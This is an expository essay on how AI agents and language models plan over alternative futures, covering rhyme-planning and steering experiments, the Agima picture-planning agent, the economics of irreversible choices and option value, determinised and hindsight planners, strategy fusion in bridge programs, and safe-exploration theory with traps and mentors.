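Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they might find a rhyme only when they reach the end of a line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to "rabbit".

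Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A similar change at other points in the rabbit couplet had no effect.

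Here two alternative last words were present in the model at once, and changing them changed what it wrote. The experiment doesn't show that the model had worked out a line leading to each word and compared the lines. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say this may be because their method missed some features, or because the model doesn't always plan.

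*What's the plan?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for planning of this kind. The model's representation of a later word has to help cause that word, and the words in between have to make the later word more likely. The paper uses simpler methods than Lindsey and colleagues did, and shows that steering the internal activity of many models can change the rhyme they write or the answer they give.

A probe may find a future word in a model's state even if the model doesn't use that information to choose the word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on couplets completed by models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the larger models, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word about eight tokens later. Ma and Rui then replaced the model's state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in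 up to 63% of attempts, although they used only five pairs of poems and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The other models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and replacing the state at that word changed the rhyme. They had information about the future at the line break but didn't rely on it. The experiment also involves only one expected rhyme, so it doesn't show that a model represents two alternative endings, even in Gemma's case.

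### Answers a model might have given

A reasoning model can reach different answers to the same question, depending on which tokens it picks. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a way to map these alternatives. Researchers return to each token in a finished text, substitute other tokens that the model considered likely there, let it continue many times, and count the final answers. In GPT-3.5, they found single tokens that redirected the rest of the text. Because the researchers generated the alternatives afterwards, the map shows what the model could have written but not whether it considered any of those alternatives.

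Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for the alternatives inside a small model, Llama-3.2 3B. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75 instead. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly but then wrote "loss". Before that word, many continuations reached the right answer, but afterwards nearly all ended in a 3% loss.

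The researchers tried to steer the model to the right answer by adding a pattern to its internal activity. The pattern was the difference between the model's average activity in texts that reached this answer and in texts that reached another. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. It tended to work better at positions in the text where the model was more likely to give the right answer without steering (correlation 0.57).

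They also trained a linear probe to predict the whole distribution of final answers from the model's activity at a single token. Its error was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always naming the most common answer scores 0.85. A probe that used the activity of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, on the same text had an error of 0.19. Most of the information the probe used was therefore available to another model processing the same text, and Llama's own activity added a little more. That addition is uncertain, because the test covered only ten problems and Gemma, the smaller model, may have represented the text less well.

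Even if Llama's activity contains this information, it may be only a forecast of the model's own behaviour, like the forecast nodes in a planner's tree. A person can know they are equally likely to order fish or pasta without imagining either meal. The steering experiment doesn't settle this, because it pushed the model towards an answer without changing any prediction of where a line of reasoning would lead.

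*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses path-finding puzzles. Each puzzle has two correct paths and a decoy path, none of which share nodes. When the model solves a puzzle by one correct path, the researchers measure how much information its activity before the answer contains about the other correct path, and divide this by how much it contains about the decoy. They take a ratio above one as a sign that the model also represents the correct path it didn't follow.

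*Before the Choice* (2026) describes the result as evidence that models preserve information about unused correct continuations in several tasks, but explains why this is hard to interpret. The model might have computed where each path leads. It might have encoded only the connections between places, as a driver who knows the town has information about both roads to the station without having considered either. Or the decoder that reads the model's activity might have learned to reconstruct the path. All three could be true. To find out whether the unused path affects the decision, researchers would have to change the model's representation of that path and see whether the model's choice changes.

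### Agima draws its futures

An agent can also write out its alternatives. That makes them easy to read, but a written account of a decision can differ from the process that produced it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had actually estimated the rough size of the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. So researchers still have to test whether an agent's written plans affect what it does.

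*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, an agent that plans in words and pictures. A single network with 14 billion parameters proposes a move, draws the predicted board, and treats the drawing as its next observation. Agima can plan a whole series of moves this way before making the first. The researchers trained it to use the drawings in three ways, with different examples built from the same puzzles.

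In a linear rollout, the agent draws the result of each move in one plan and follows that plan, so it imagines only one future.

In counterfactual branching, the agent still follows one main plan, but at some points it draws the result of a different move, rejects that move, and returns to the plan. To make the training examples, the researchers searched for positions where the expert's push kept the puzzle solvable but another legal push made it unsolvable, and they inserted up to three of these bad pushes into each example. Every alternative the agent saw in these examples was therefore a mistake, so it could have learned to reject whatever it drew in a branch without judging the result.

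In forward thinking, the agent draws two complete plans from the same position and chooses between them. In each Sokoban example, one plan was the expert's, and the other began with a different push and then followed the best continuation a search program could find. Both plans solved the puzzle in 79% of the examples, and at least one got stuck in the rest. The agent learned to choose a plan that worked, or the shorter one if both did. The plans appeared in random order, so the agent couldn't learn to favor the first or the second.

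The researchers first used linear rollouts to check whether the drawings mattered. They trained the agent on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four, letting it see the real board once every five moves. It solved 40%, while a version trained to plan without drawings solved 2%. They then replaced the first agent's drawings with other images while it planned. It solved 1% with blank grey images, 0% with copies of the last real board, and 43% with correct images of the boards its moves would produce.

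Some of the collapse with grey images may have happened because the agent had never trained on them. But that can't explain why correct images helped. They helped much more in other games, raising success from 37% to 81% in Pacman. The content of the imagined future clearly affected the agent's actions, but each plan contained only one future, so the test doesn't show that the agent compared several.

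### When comparison helped

The researchers made harder puzzles and had the agent plan the entire solution from a single look at the board. "Deadlock" puzzles contain legal pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable, though this becomes apparent only later. "Structural fork" puzzles offer several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 puzzles solved.

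| Puzzles | Linear rollout | Branching | Forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Structural fork, 2 boxes | 87% | 84% | 93% |
| Structural fork, 3 boxes | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Structural fork, 4 boxes | 22% | 32% | 22% |

Each row covers only 100 puzzles, so a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The only clear effect is the rise from 22% to 60% when the agent compared complete plans for two boxes. Branching made no difference on the three-box deadlock puzzles. Its largest gain was 10 points, with four boxes at a structural fork, which is at most weak evidence that it helps.

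Branching may have helped so little with deadlocks because each branch is one move long, so the agent has to recognise from a single drawing that the puzzle is lost. A complete plan can show the consequences, but for four boxes it needs many drawings, and an error in any of them can spoil the rest. On ordinary four-box puzzles, success with linear rollouts fell from 40% to 19% when the agent was no longer shown the current board every five moves. Such errors could explain why forward thinking stopped helping with four boxes.

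The results in Pacman were more consistent. The researchers designed puzzles in which eating the nearer food first always ends with the ghost catching Pacman, while going for the farther food first can succeed. Comparing two complete plans raised success on all five sets, from 22% to 54% on one of them.

An agent can do well on such puzzles without drawing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that Google released earlier in 2026, solved 74% of the two-box deadlock puzzles without any training on them, more than any version of Agima at this stage. Its score fell to 19% with four boxes.

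### When the agent looks for another plan

In these examples, the researchers had decided when the agent should compare plans. They then used reinforcement learning to let the agent learn when to do so. It practised on ordinary three-box puzzles and was rewarded only for solving them. Training adjusted what the agent wrote, including its decisions to try another plan, but gave no direct feedback on the drawings.

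The researchers tested the effect of this training on 400 deadlock and structural fork puzzles with three or four boxes. Before the training, the forward-thinking agent drew a second plan in 79% of the puzzles, usually because it had set out to compare two. After 200 training steps, it drew a second plan in only 31%, each time after judging that the first would fail, and sometimes went on to a third. None of the original examples showed this way of planning. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 41.0%, while the average number of moves it imagined fell from 27.8 to 22.2.

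In Leahy and Carey's terms, the agent's behaviour is now mixed. When a plan fails in simulation, the agent goes back to the real position and looks for another plan, so it doesn't treat the imagined failure as fact. But if the first plan appears to succeed, it accepts that single simulation without considering any alternatives.

The agent's predictions of failure were reliable. When the researchers carried out the first plans it had rejected, between 95.5% and 100% of them failed, depending on the set of puzzles. The published figures imply that its predictions of success were much less reliable. In 277 of the 400 puzzles, the agent drew only one plan, and it solved 164 of the 400. Even if all the solved puzzles were among those 277, at least 113 of the single plans failed. About 120 of the rejected first plans would also have failed, so the agent caught at most about half of its bad first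 plans. Robot models that predict success for failing actions make the same kind of error, and here the error also stops the agent from looking for an alternative.

In Sokoban, an agent that stops at the first plan that works loses no reward if its prediction is right, because any solution earns the full reward. Stopping there would be a greater disadvantage in a task where one successful plan leaves the agent with many later options and another leaves it with none, because the agent would never generate a second plan to compare with the first.

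The branching agent, by contrast, examined slightly more alternatives, averaging 1.89 per puzzle, up from 1.70. More of its branches came at positions where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable. Its success rate rose from 30.0% to 50.3%, a larger gain than the forward-thinking agent's, and like that agent, it imagined fewer moves in total. Looking one move ahead had barely helped when the agent copied examples, but it may therefore be useful once the agent learns where to look. The agent with linear rollouts also improved substantially, so only part of the gain can come from branching. The success rate of the version without drawings rose from almost zero to about 15% on the practice puzzles and stayed near zero on the harder ones.

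A more direct test of whether the agent compares futures would replace only the drawing of a rejected push. For example, if the agent draws a box stuck in a corner, researchers could swap in a drawing where the box has reached its target. If the agent then makes the push, its prediction for the rejected action was guiding its choice. If it still rejects the push, it may have learned only to reject any alternative drawn in a branch.

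## How the representation of branches changes irreversible choices

Two agents with the same goal and the same correct probabilities can both compare several futures before acting, yet only one takes an irreversible action. They may differ only in how they treat the choices they will make later.

Suppose a program manages a company's storage and can permanently delete an old archive. Deleting it now frees space worth 10. With probability 0.1, somebody will need the archive, which is then worth 60. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The program can also wait a week, which loses 1 in value. By then it will know whether anybody needs the archive, and deleting it will still free space worth 10.

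A single-future planner predicts only the most likely future, in which nobody needs the archive. In that future, deleting the archive now is worth 10, deleting it next week is worth 9, and keeping it is worth 0, so the planner deletes it now.

A fixed-plan planner considers both futures with the right probabilities, but it chooses every step of its plan now. Keeping the archive is worth 0.1 × 60 = 6 on average, and deleting it now is worth 10, so this planner also deletes the archive.

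A branching planner places next week's choice after next week's news. If somebody needs the archive, it will keep it and end up with 60 − 1 = 59. If nobody does, it will delete it and end up with 10 − 1 = 9. Waiting is therefore worth

0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 9 = 14,

and the branching planner waits. The option value, meaning the extra expected value of keeping the choice open until more is known, is 14 − 10 = 4.

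The branching planner maximises the same average as the others, so it is no more cautious, and nine times out of ten it deletes the archive a week late and is 1 worse off. If p is the probability that somebody will need the archive, waiting is worth 9 + 50p and deleting immediately is worth 10, so the branching planner waits once p exceeds 2%. The fixed-plan planner deletes until p reaches about 17%, and the single-future planner until it reaches 50%. Branching can't correct the model's estimate of p, so if the model wrongly puts it at 1%, even the branching planner deletes immediately. An agent's competence at ordinary tasks is least informative about how well its model estimates the probability of rare outcomes.

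Replanning every week doesn't change the fixed-plan planner's first choice. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) compares an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start with one that replans at every step but always assumes it will learn nothing more. Their later choices can differ, but their first choice is the same, so if that choice is to delete the archive, replanning can't undo it.

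The value of waiting also depends on what the agent will do next week. Suppose it reads the news and acts on it with probability q, and otherwise deletes the archive anyway. Waiting is then worth 9 + 5q, so the agent should delete now if q is less than 1/5.

### When irreversibility favours waiting

Economists showed in the 1970s that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will favour irreversible options too much, even if the planner cares only about the average result and not about risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the decision whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a motorway around Paris that might run through public forests.

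Fisher and Hanemann's version of the argument shows where the bias comes from. For any first action, compare its value when later choices can respond to news with its value when they can't. The difference has the form

E[max (value of each later choice)] − max (E[value of each later choice]),

where the first maximum uses the news and the second doesn't. This is never negative, because an agent that receives news can always ignore it. It measures what later information is worth after that action. For deleting the archive it is zero, since no news can change anything. For waiting it is 14 − 9 = 5. A planner that ignores future news therefore undervalues waiting and values deletion correctly, so its mistakes all favour deletion.

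The news is worth 5 before subtracting the 1 lost by waiting for it, which gives the 4 above. If more than 5 were lost by waiting, deleting now would be right. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment. A firm should go ahead with a project only when deferring it would cost more than the firm can expect to gain by waiting.

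The argument requires three conditions. The information must be able to change the agent's later choice, it must arrive whatever the agent does now, and it must not matter to any choice that remains after the irreversible action. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more general condition, that information becomes more valuable as the agent's flexibility increases.

The argument favours flexibility, which sometimes requires action because doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a lake where nutrients from sewage make algae multiply and trout decline. If the pollution continues for long enough, another species may take the trout's place, and then the trout won't return even in clean water. Waiting for more research may therefore close options that building a treatment plant would keep open. Likewise, if the archive is on a failing disk,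 copying it now preserves the choice.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what can't be reversed from what would never be worth reversing. Someone could convert a steel mill on the shore into a bowling alley, but they still treat the decision to build the mill as irreversible if converting it could never be worthwhile. A trout population, on the other hand, could die out without affecting their argument if the trout mattered little compared with everything else at stake. A planner therefore can't judge how much an irreversible action matters just from which states it could still reach afterward.

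The result is less clear if the damage becomes final only after a delay. A town that keeps polluting this year may still be able to save the lake next year, so news that arrives in between is useful to that town too. The prospect of learning could then strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. Fisher and Hanemann expect it to usually strengthen the case, but they leave this to case studies.

Learning by acting is an exception that matters more for agents. Suppose there are 100 similar archives, and either people will need all of them, with probability 0.1, or they will need none. Suppose also that no news arrives by itself, and the only way to find out is to delete one and see whether anybody complains. Deleting all 100 brings 1,000, and keeping them all is worth 600 on average. Deleting one first is worth

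0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (10 + 99 × 60) = 1,495.

The best plan starts with an irreversible action, because that action produces the information.

Other exceptions arise when the agent chooses how much to do as well as whether to act. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) showed that if every later extension of a project has a fixed cost, the best initial scale may be larger than a short-sighted planner would choose. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a saver who will soon learn what return their savings can earn. Saving more now keeps more options open. But if the saver strongly prefers to spend about the same amount in each period, the prospect of learning can make them save less, because they expect the information to leave them better off later and want to enjoy some of that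 gain now. In simulations that separated this preference from aversion to risk, only the preference for even spending produced the exception. Narain and colleagues think that such cases are unusual and that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than earlier work suggested.

### Planning for each future as if it were known

A planner can also make the opposite mistake and overvalue its later choices. A per-future planner finds the best plan for each possible future separately, then averages the values of those plans. In the future where somebody needs the archive, the best plan is to keep it, which is worth 60. In the other future, the best plan is to delete it immediately, which is worth 10. The average is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.

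No real plan can achieve this, because the agent doesn't know which future it is in. In general,

best fixed plan ≤ true optimum ≤ average of per-future optima,

which here is 10 ≤ 14 ≤ 15. The first inequality holds because an agent that can respond to news is free to follow a fixed plan. The second holds because an agent that was told the future could still follow the best plan available without that knowledge, and might do better.

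To choose a first action, a per-future planner can find the best continuation of each action in each future and average their values. This gives 10 for deleting and 14 for waiting, so the planner correctly waits. But the calculation doesn't use the fact that waiting reveals information. If waiting revealed nothing, it would be worth only 9, because the agent could do no better than delete the archive a week late. The planner would still value waiting at 14, because it assumes the right choice next week in each future. The following week, the same calculation would favour waiting again, and the agent would lose another 1. This could continue indefinitely, because each calculation assumes that the next choice will be well informed.

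The per-future planner also won't accept a lower payoff in exchange for information. Suppose the program could either wait and check, which lowers its payoff by 1, or wait without checking at no loss. The planner would value the first option at 14 and the second at 15, so it would choose not to check.

Waiting too long for the archive wastes a little money each week, but the same mistake can do much more harm when the irreversible step comes before the choice. For example, a one-way corridor might lead to two doors, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of −100, and nothing to show which is which. An agent can stay outside and get 0, but if it enters, it has to open one of the doors.

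Each door's result is a pair of numbers, one for each possible arrangement. The left door gives [10, −100] and the right door gives [−100, 10], so each averages −45. A per-future planner picks the better door in each arrangement before averaging, which gives [10, 10], so it values the corridor at 10 and goes in.

At the doors, the planner has to choose one action for both arrangements, so it correctly values opening either door at −45. This value shows that entering the corridor was a mistake, but the planner computes it only after it can no longer leave.

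The table shows what each planner does and what it can expect to get. In the middle row, the per-future planner gets 9 only if something makes it stop waiting after the first week.

| Problem | Single future | Fixed plan | Branching | Per future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, waiting reveals the need | deletes, 10 | deletes, 10 | waits, 14 | waits, 14 |
| Archive, waiting reveals nothing | deletes, 10 | deletes, 10 | deletes, 10 | waits, at most 9 |
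| Corridor with two doors | enters, −45 | stays out, 0 | stays out, 0 | enters, −45 |

The fixed-plan planner gets the corridor right because it undervalues later choices, and later choices in the corridor have nothing to respond to. So neither pessimism nor optimism about later choices is enough to make planning safe. The tree has to let each choice depend on exactly what the agent will know when making it.

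### The replanner that won the competition

Research on planning with known rules shows how much these differences matter in practice. In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition gave programs the rules of various small worlds, including the probabilities, and tested them in a simulator. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities. It turned each problem into one without chance, used a fast existing planner called FF to find a plan, and replanned whenever something unexpected happened (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007).

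The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner could in effect choose which outcome would occur. This version was not officially entered in the 2006 competition, but it outperformed every entrant.

The planner did so well because most of the problems let it recover from accidents. In Blocksworld, for example, it builds towers and sometimes drops a block on the table. It can pick the block up again, so a planner that doesn't account for drops loses only a little time.

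Two versions of a driving problem from 2004 show how irreversible failures affect planning programs. There are two routes to the destination, only one of which has spare tyres along it, and each drive carries a small risk of a flat tyre. In the first version, the driver can call for a spare at some cost, and both variants of the program FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the second, the driver can't call for help, so a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. Both variants of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials of this version, while another program reached it in all 30.

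The version that kept only the most likely outcome failed because its model had no flat tyres. The other version failed because, although its model included flat tyres, it could always plan on not getting one. In a problem about blocks that may explode, the two versions succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 trials respectively. Both still did better than any other program, including those that reasoned about probabilities, which is little use if the planner can't finish in time.

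Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems a replanner of this kind will get wrong. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post on their work, lists the conditions. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. It must also have a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, that the agent can make less likely without giving up on the goal. Careful planning doesn't help if the agent can't avoid the dead ends.

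Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it leads to a broken neck 40% of the time. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome assumes that the climb will succeed, and one that treats outcomes as choices can assume the same, so both climb down because that plan is shorter. One fix is to give each outcome a penalty of −log(its probability). The climb then has a penalty of −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a penalty of 0, so the planner calls. But this method finds only the most likely single chain of events leading to the goal, and in many other problems the best plan is a different one.

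Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler fix on the exploding blocks. They simulated each first action several times, let FF-Replan choose every later action, and compared the average results. This did significantly better than FF-Replan alone. The method searches only one step ahead, but it averages over chance outcomes and predicts the agent's later behaviour instead of assuming the best.

### Planning in hindsight

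Yoon and colleagues also suggested hindsight optimisation, a form of per-future planning. The program randomly samples the outcomes of all chance events in advance, plans with those outcomes fixed, and repeats this for many samples. Unlike FF-Replan, it can't choose which outcomes occur, but each plan still relies on knowing them in advance. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon et al., 2008) found that this method beat FF-Replan on many problems. The paper also gives conditions under which the method is guaranteed to work and examples where it fails.

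The choice depends on how the program combines the plans. The 2007 paper proposed taking the first action that came up most often, which would wrongly delete the archive. In the nine futures out of ten where nobody needs the archive, the best first action is to delete it now. In the remaining one, it is to keep the archive for good without paying to wait. Waiting is the best first action overall, but it isn't the best in any single future, because an agent that already knows the future learns nothing by waiting. Averaging the value of each action avoids this mistake, but it still overvalues the corridor.

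Any method that samples futures can also miss an important one. If a planner draws ten futures for the archive, the probability that nobody needs it in any of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in that case even a branching planner will delete it.

### The missing queen

In card games, the future depends on cards that other players already hold. Bridge programs commonly sample possible arrangements of the hidden cards, solve each one as if all the cards were face up, and choose the card with the best average result. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that this can't in general find the best play, even with a large sample. They traced the failure to two problems, one of which they called strategy fusion. The program combines plans that each suit a different arrangement into one strategy that no player could follow, since the player can't tell which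 arrangement is real.

*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives an example in which the declarer and partner hold every high spade except the queen. The right way to play the suit depends on which opponent has the queen. A program that evaluates each possible deal with the cards face up always takes all four tricks, so it counts them as certain. A real player, who can't see the queen, has about a 50% chance of taking all four. This is the same error as in the example of the corridor with two doors. It can also affect the bidding, where the program may commit to a number of tricks that it can take only by finding the queen.

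A good player would first play other suits to learn how the cards are distributed before deciding where to look for the queen. The program assigns no value to doing this because it plans as if the queen's location will be revealed anyway. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* describes a competition that included three games designed to test whether programs could value information, which none of the competitors could do.

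The other problem Frank and Basin describe, non-locality, arises when an opponent knows more than the planner. Suppose there are three possible deals, and the declarer can choose a line of play that wins only in the first, [1, 0, 0], or one that wins in the other two, [0, 1, 1]. The second line looks better. But the opponents know all the cards and can instead steer play to a position where the declarer wins only in the first deal, which they will do in the second and third deals. Planning to play [0, 1, 1] therefore wins in no deal, while planning to play [1, 0, 0] wins in the first. The right choice at one fork depends on what the opponents could do elsewhere, so comparing averages at each fork isn't enough. Cazenave and Ventos's algorithm deals with this by keeping every list of wins and losses that no other list beats, and choosing between them only at the root.

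Assuming that players know the hidden facts can also make a game look worse than it is. In an example from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024), a player can leave with a payoff of −0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors, which is worth 0 on average against a good opponent. A per-future planner assumes the opponent will see each hidden choice and beat it, so it expects to lose 1 by playing and chooses to leave.

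Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, measured the loss in performance on a large set of bridge problems. Planning separately for each arrangement solved 66% of them, while a method designed to avoid both problems solved over 95%. Cazenave and Ventos report that the best bridge programs of 2019 still planned for each arrangement separately. FF-Replan also showed that an approximate method can be hard to beat when it is fast and usually right.

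Strategy fusion is still a concern for current game-playing programs. *MAPLE* (2026), which adapts the AlphaZero family to games with hidden information, describes a common remedy. The program still samples possible arrangements, but it records all the results in one shared tree, where each node groups together the situations the player can't tell apart. The choice between the two doors is therefore a single node. "Open the left door" scores 10 in half of the samples and −100 in the other half, so its value averages about −45, and the corridor no longer looks attractive.

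### How today's planners would treat the archive

RoboJEPA has the limits of both the single-future and fixed-plan planners, so it would choose to delete in the archive task. Replanning after every action wouldn't help, for the reason Fisher and Hanemann gave. The same is true of other planners that use the cross-entropy method on fixed sequences with a model that predicts a single outcome. This hardly matters for grasping a block on a table, because the robot can usually try again.

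The original MuZero would wait, but for the wrong reason. If it had kept archives only when somebody needed them, it would value "wait, then keep" at 59, the same mistake as with the bears in the forest. A deep search might then give up far more than 5 to wait. Stochastic MuZero, which uses chance nodes, is the clearest case of a branching planner with a learned model. It should arrive at a value of about 14 if its model has learned the probabilities.

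Dreamer gets a similar result without a tree, because its policy can learn to keep the archive after one kind of news and delete it after the other. At each step of a rollout, the latent state must contain only what the agent would know by that step. If the state held the position of the good door before any observation revealed it, the policy would open that door in every rollout, and the corridor would look worth 10.

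Developers could introduce the same error when they plan with a generative video model. A planner might fix the model's random numbers, search for the best actions under them, repeat this with other random numbers and average the best scores. This method is hindsight optimisation, and a planner using it would walk into the corridor. The planner could avoid this by scoring every sequence of actions on all the random numbers before picking one, but it would then be a fixed-plan planner, which deletes the archive.

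Agents that plan in words or pictures usually produce one sequence of events at a time. An agent that, like Agima, accepts the first plan that appears to succeed would probably imagine deleting the archive, predict that nobody would miss it, and delete it. But a plan in words can easily include a condition, such as "ask whether anybody needs the archive, and delete it if nobody does". An agent that writes and follows this plan has made a branching plan without building a tree.

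## Learning about actions that cannot be undone

The branching planner waits before deleting the archive only if its model estimates a greater than 2% chance that somebody will need it. An agent can't practise an irreversible action, so it has to learn how likely each consequence is from cases that seem similar, from records of what happened to other agents, or from instruction.

### Two worlds that look alike until the first mistake

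Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of the difficulty. An agent has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it enters a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. In a second world, a and b swap roles.

Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds. If it chooses action a first with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so in one of them it loses everything at least half the time. A cleverer program can't do better, because the agent may not observe any difference between the worlds until it is in the trap.

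Learning theorists measure a learner by its regret, the gap between its total reward and the best possible total. They usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. Here the expected regret in whichever world is worse for the learner is at least 500 after 1,000 steps and at least 500,000 after a million, so no learner can succeed in both worlds.

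Most guarantees avoid irreversible actions by assumption. Some require a communicating environment, where nothing is irreversible, and others require that the agent be periodically returned to the start. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a guarantee can also avoid the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap performs perfectly, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

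### Agents that try everything

Even this lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that meet it in every environment a computer could simulate. In any of these environments, such an agent's expected reward approaches the best available from wherever it is. They call this asymptotic optimality.

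Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof n times, with bad results, and never does so again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more jump. The agent would miss that reward if it were in that world, so an agent that is optimal in every computable world has to jump again. The same argument applies after every later jump, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

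If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that chance is below 1% after 460 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting in the real world could hardly lose every such opportunity without losing most of its other abilities.

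The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also gives no time by which the disaster must happen, and it applies only to agents with a very ambitious goal, so it doesn't show that disaster is inevitable for every learning robot.

AIXI, which plans by weighing all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and can stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never gives a reward. The agent initially assigns this last possibility a probability of 1/2. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and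 gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Any further try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps taking the safe action and may miss a higher reward. One of the three researchers recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never found out.

Whether such an agent jumps depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. In Kosoy's example, an agent that gives both worlds equal probability has no reason to prefer either action, so it needs information from someone else.

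### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent ranks its candidate world models by how probable they are, given what it has seen. It keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief. Then it looks for the plan π with the best worst case among the models ν it has kept:

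max_π min_ν V(π, ν).

In Kosoy's example, an agent that believes equally in both worlds and has β = 0.95 keeps both under consideration. Action a is worth nothing in one world and b is worth nothing in the other, so every plan has a worst case of 0, which is one of the conditions under which the agent asks its mentor. It also asks when it estimates that the mentor might do much better. Over time, the probability of asking falls to zero, and the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor.

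The safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the agent's initial belief in a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The designers needn't describe E or know that it is bad. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this model, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero.

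The model therefore has to include the bad branch with enough weight, though a crude version of it will do. If that weight, w_E, is one in a million, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and reducing the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The guarantee also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent this cautious would avoid being the first to do something wonderful.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's candidates, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that checking whether the event E has happened is within the computing limits of the agent's models. To rule out a catastrophe altogether, we also have to trust the mentor not to cause it. The computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to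 get there.

Kosoy's own answer, delegation to an adviser, relies more on what the agent can infer from the adviser's choices. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes how the environment works and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that hypothesis, and starts to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent lets the adviser choose instead.

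In the two-action example, the agent needs to delegate only once. An adviser that never enters traps takes a in the first world and b in the second, so the agent can tell from the adviser's choice which world it is in. The agent then knows which action leads to the trap without anyone entering it.

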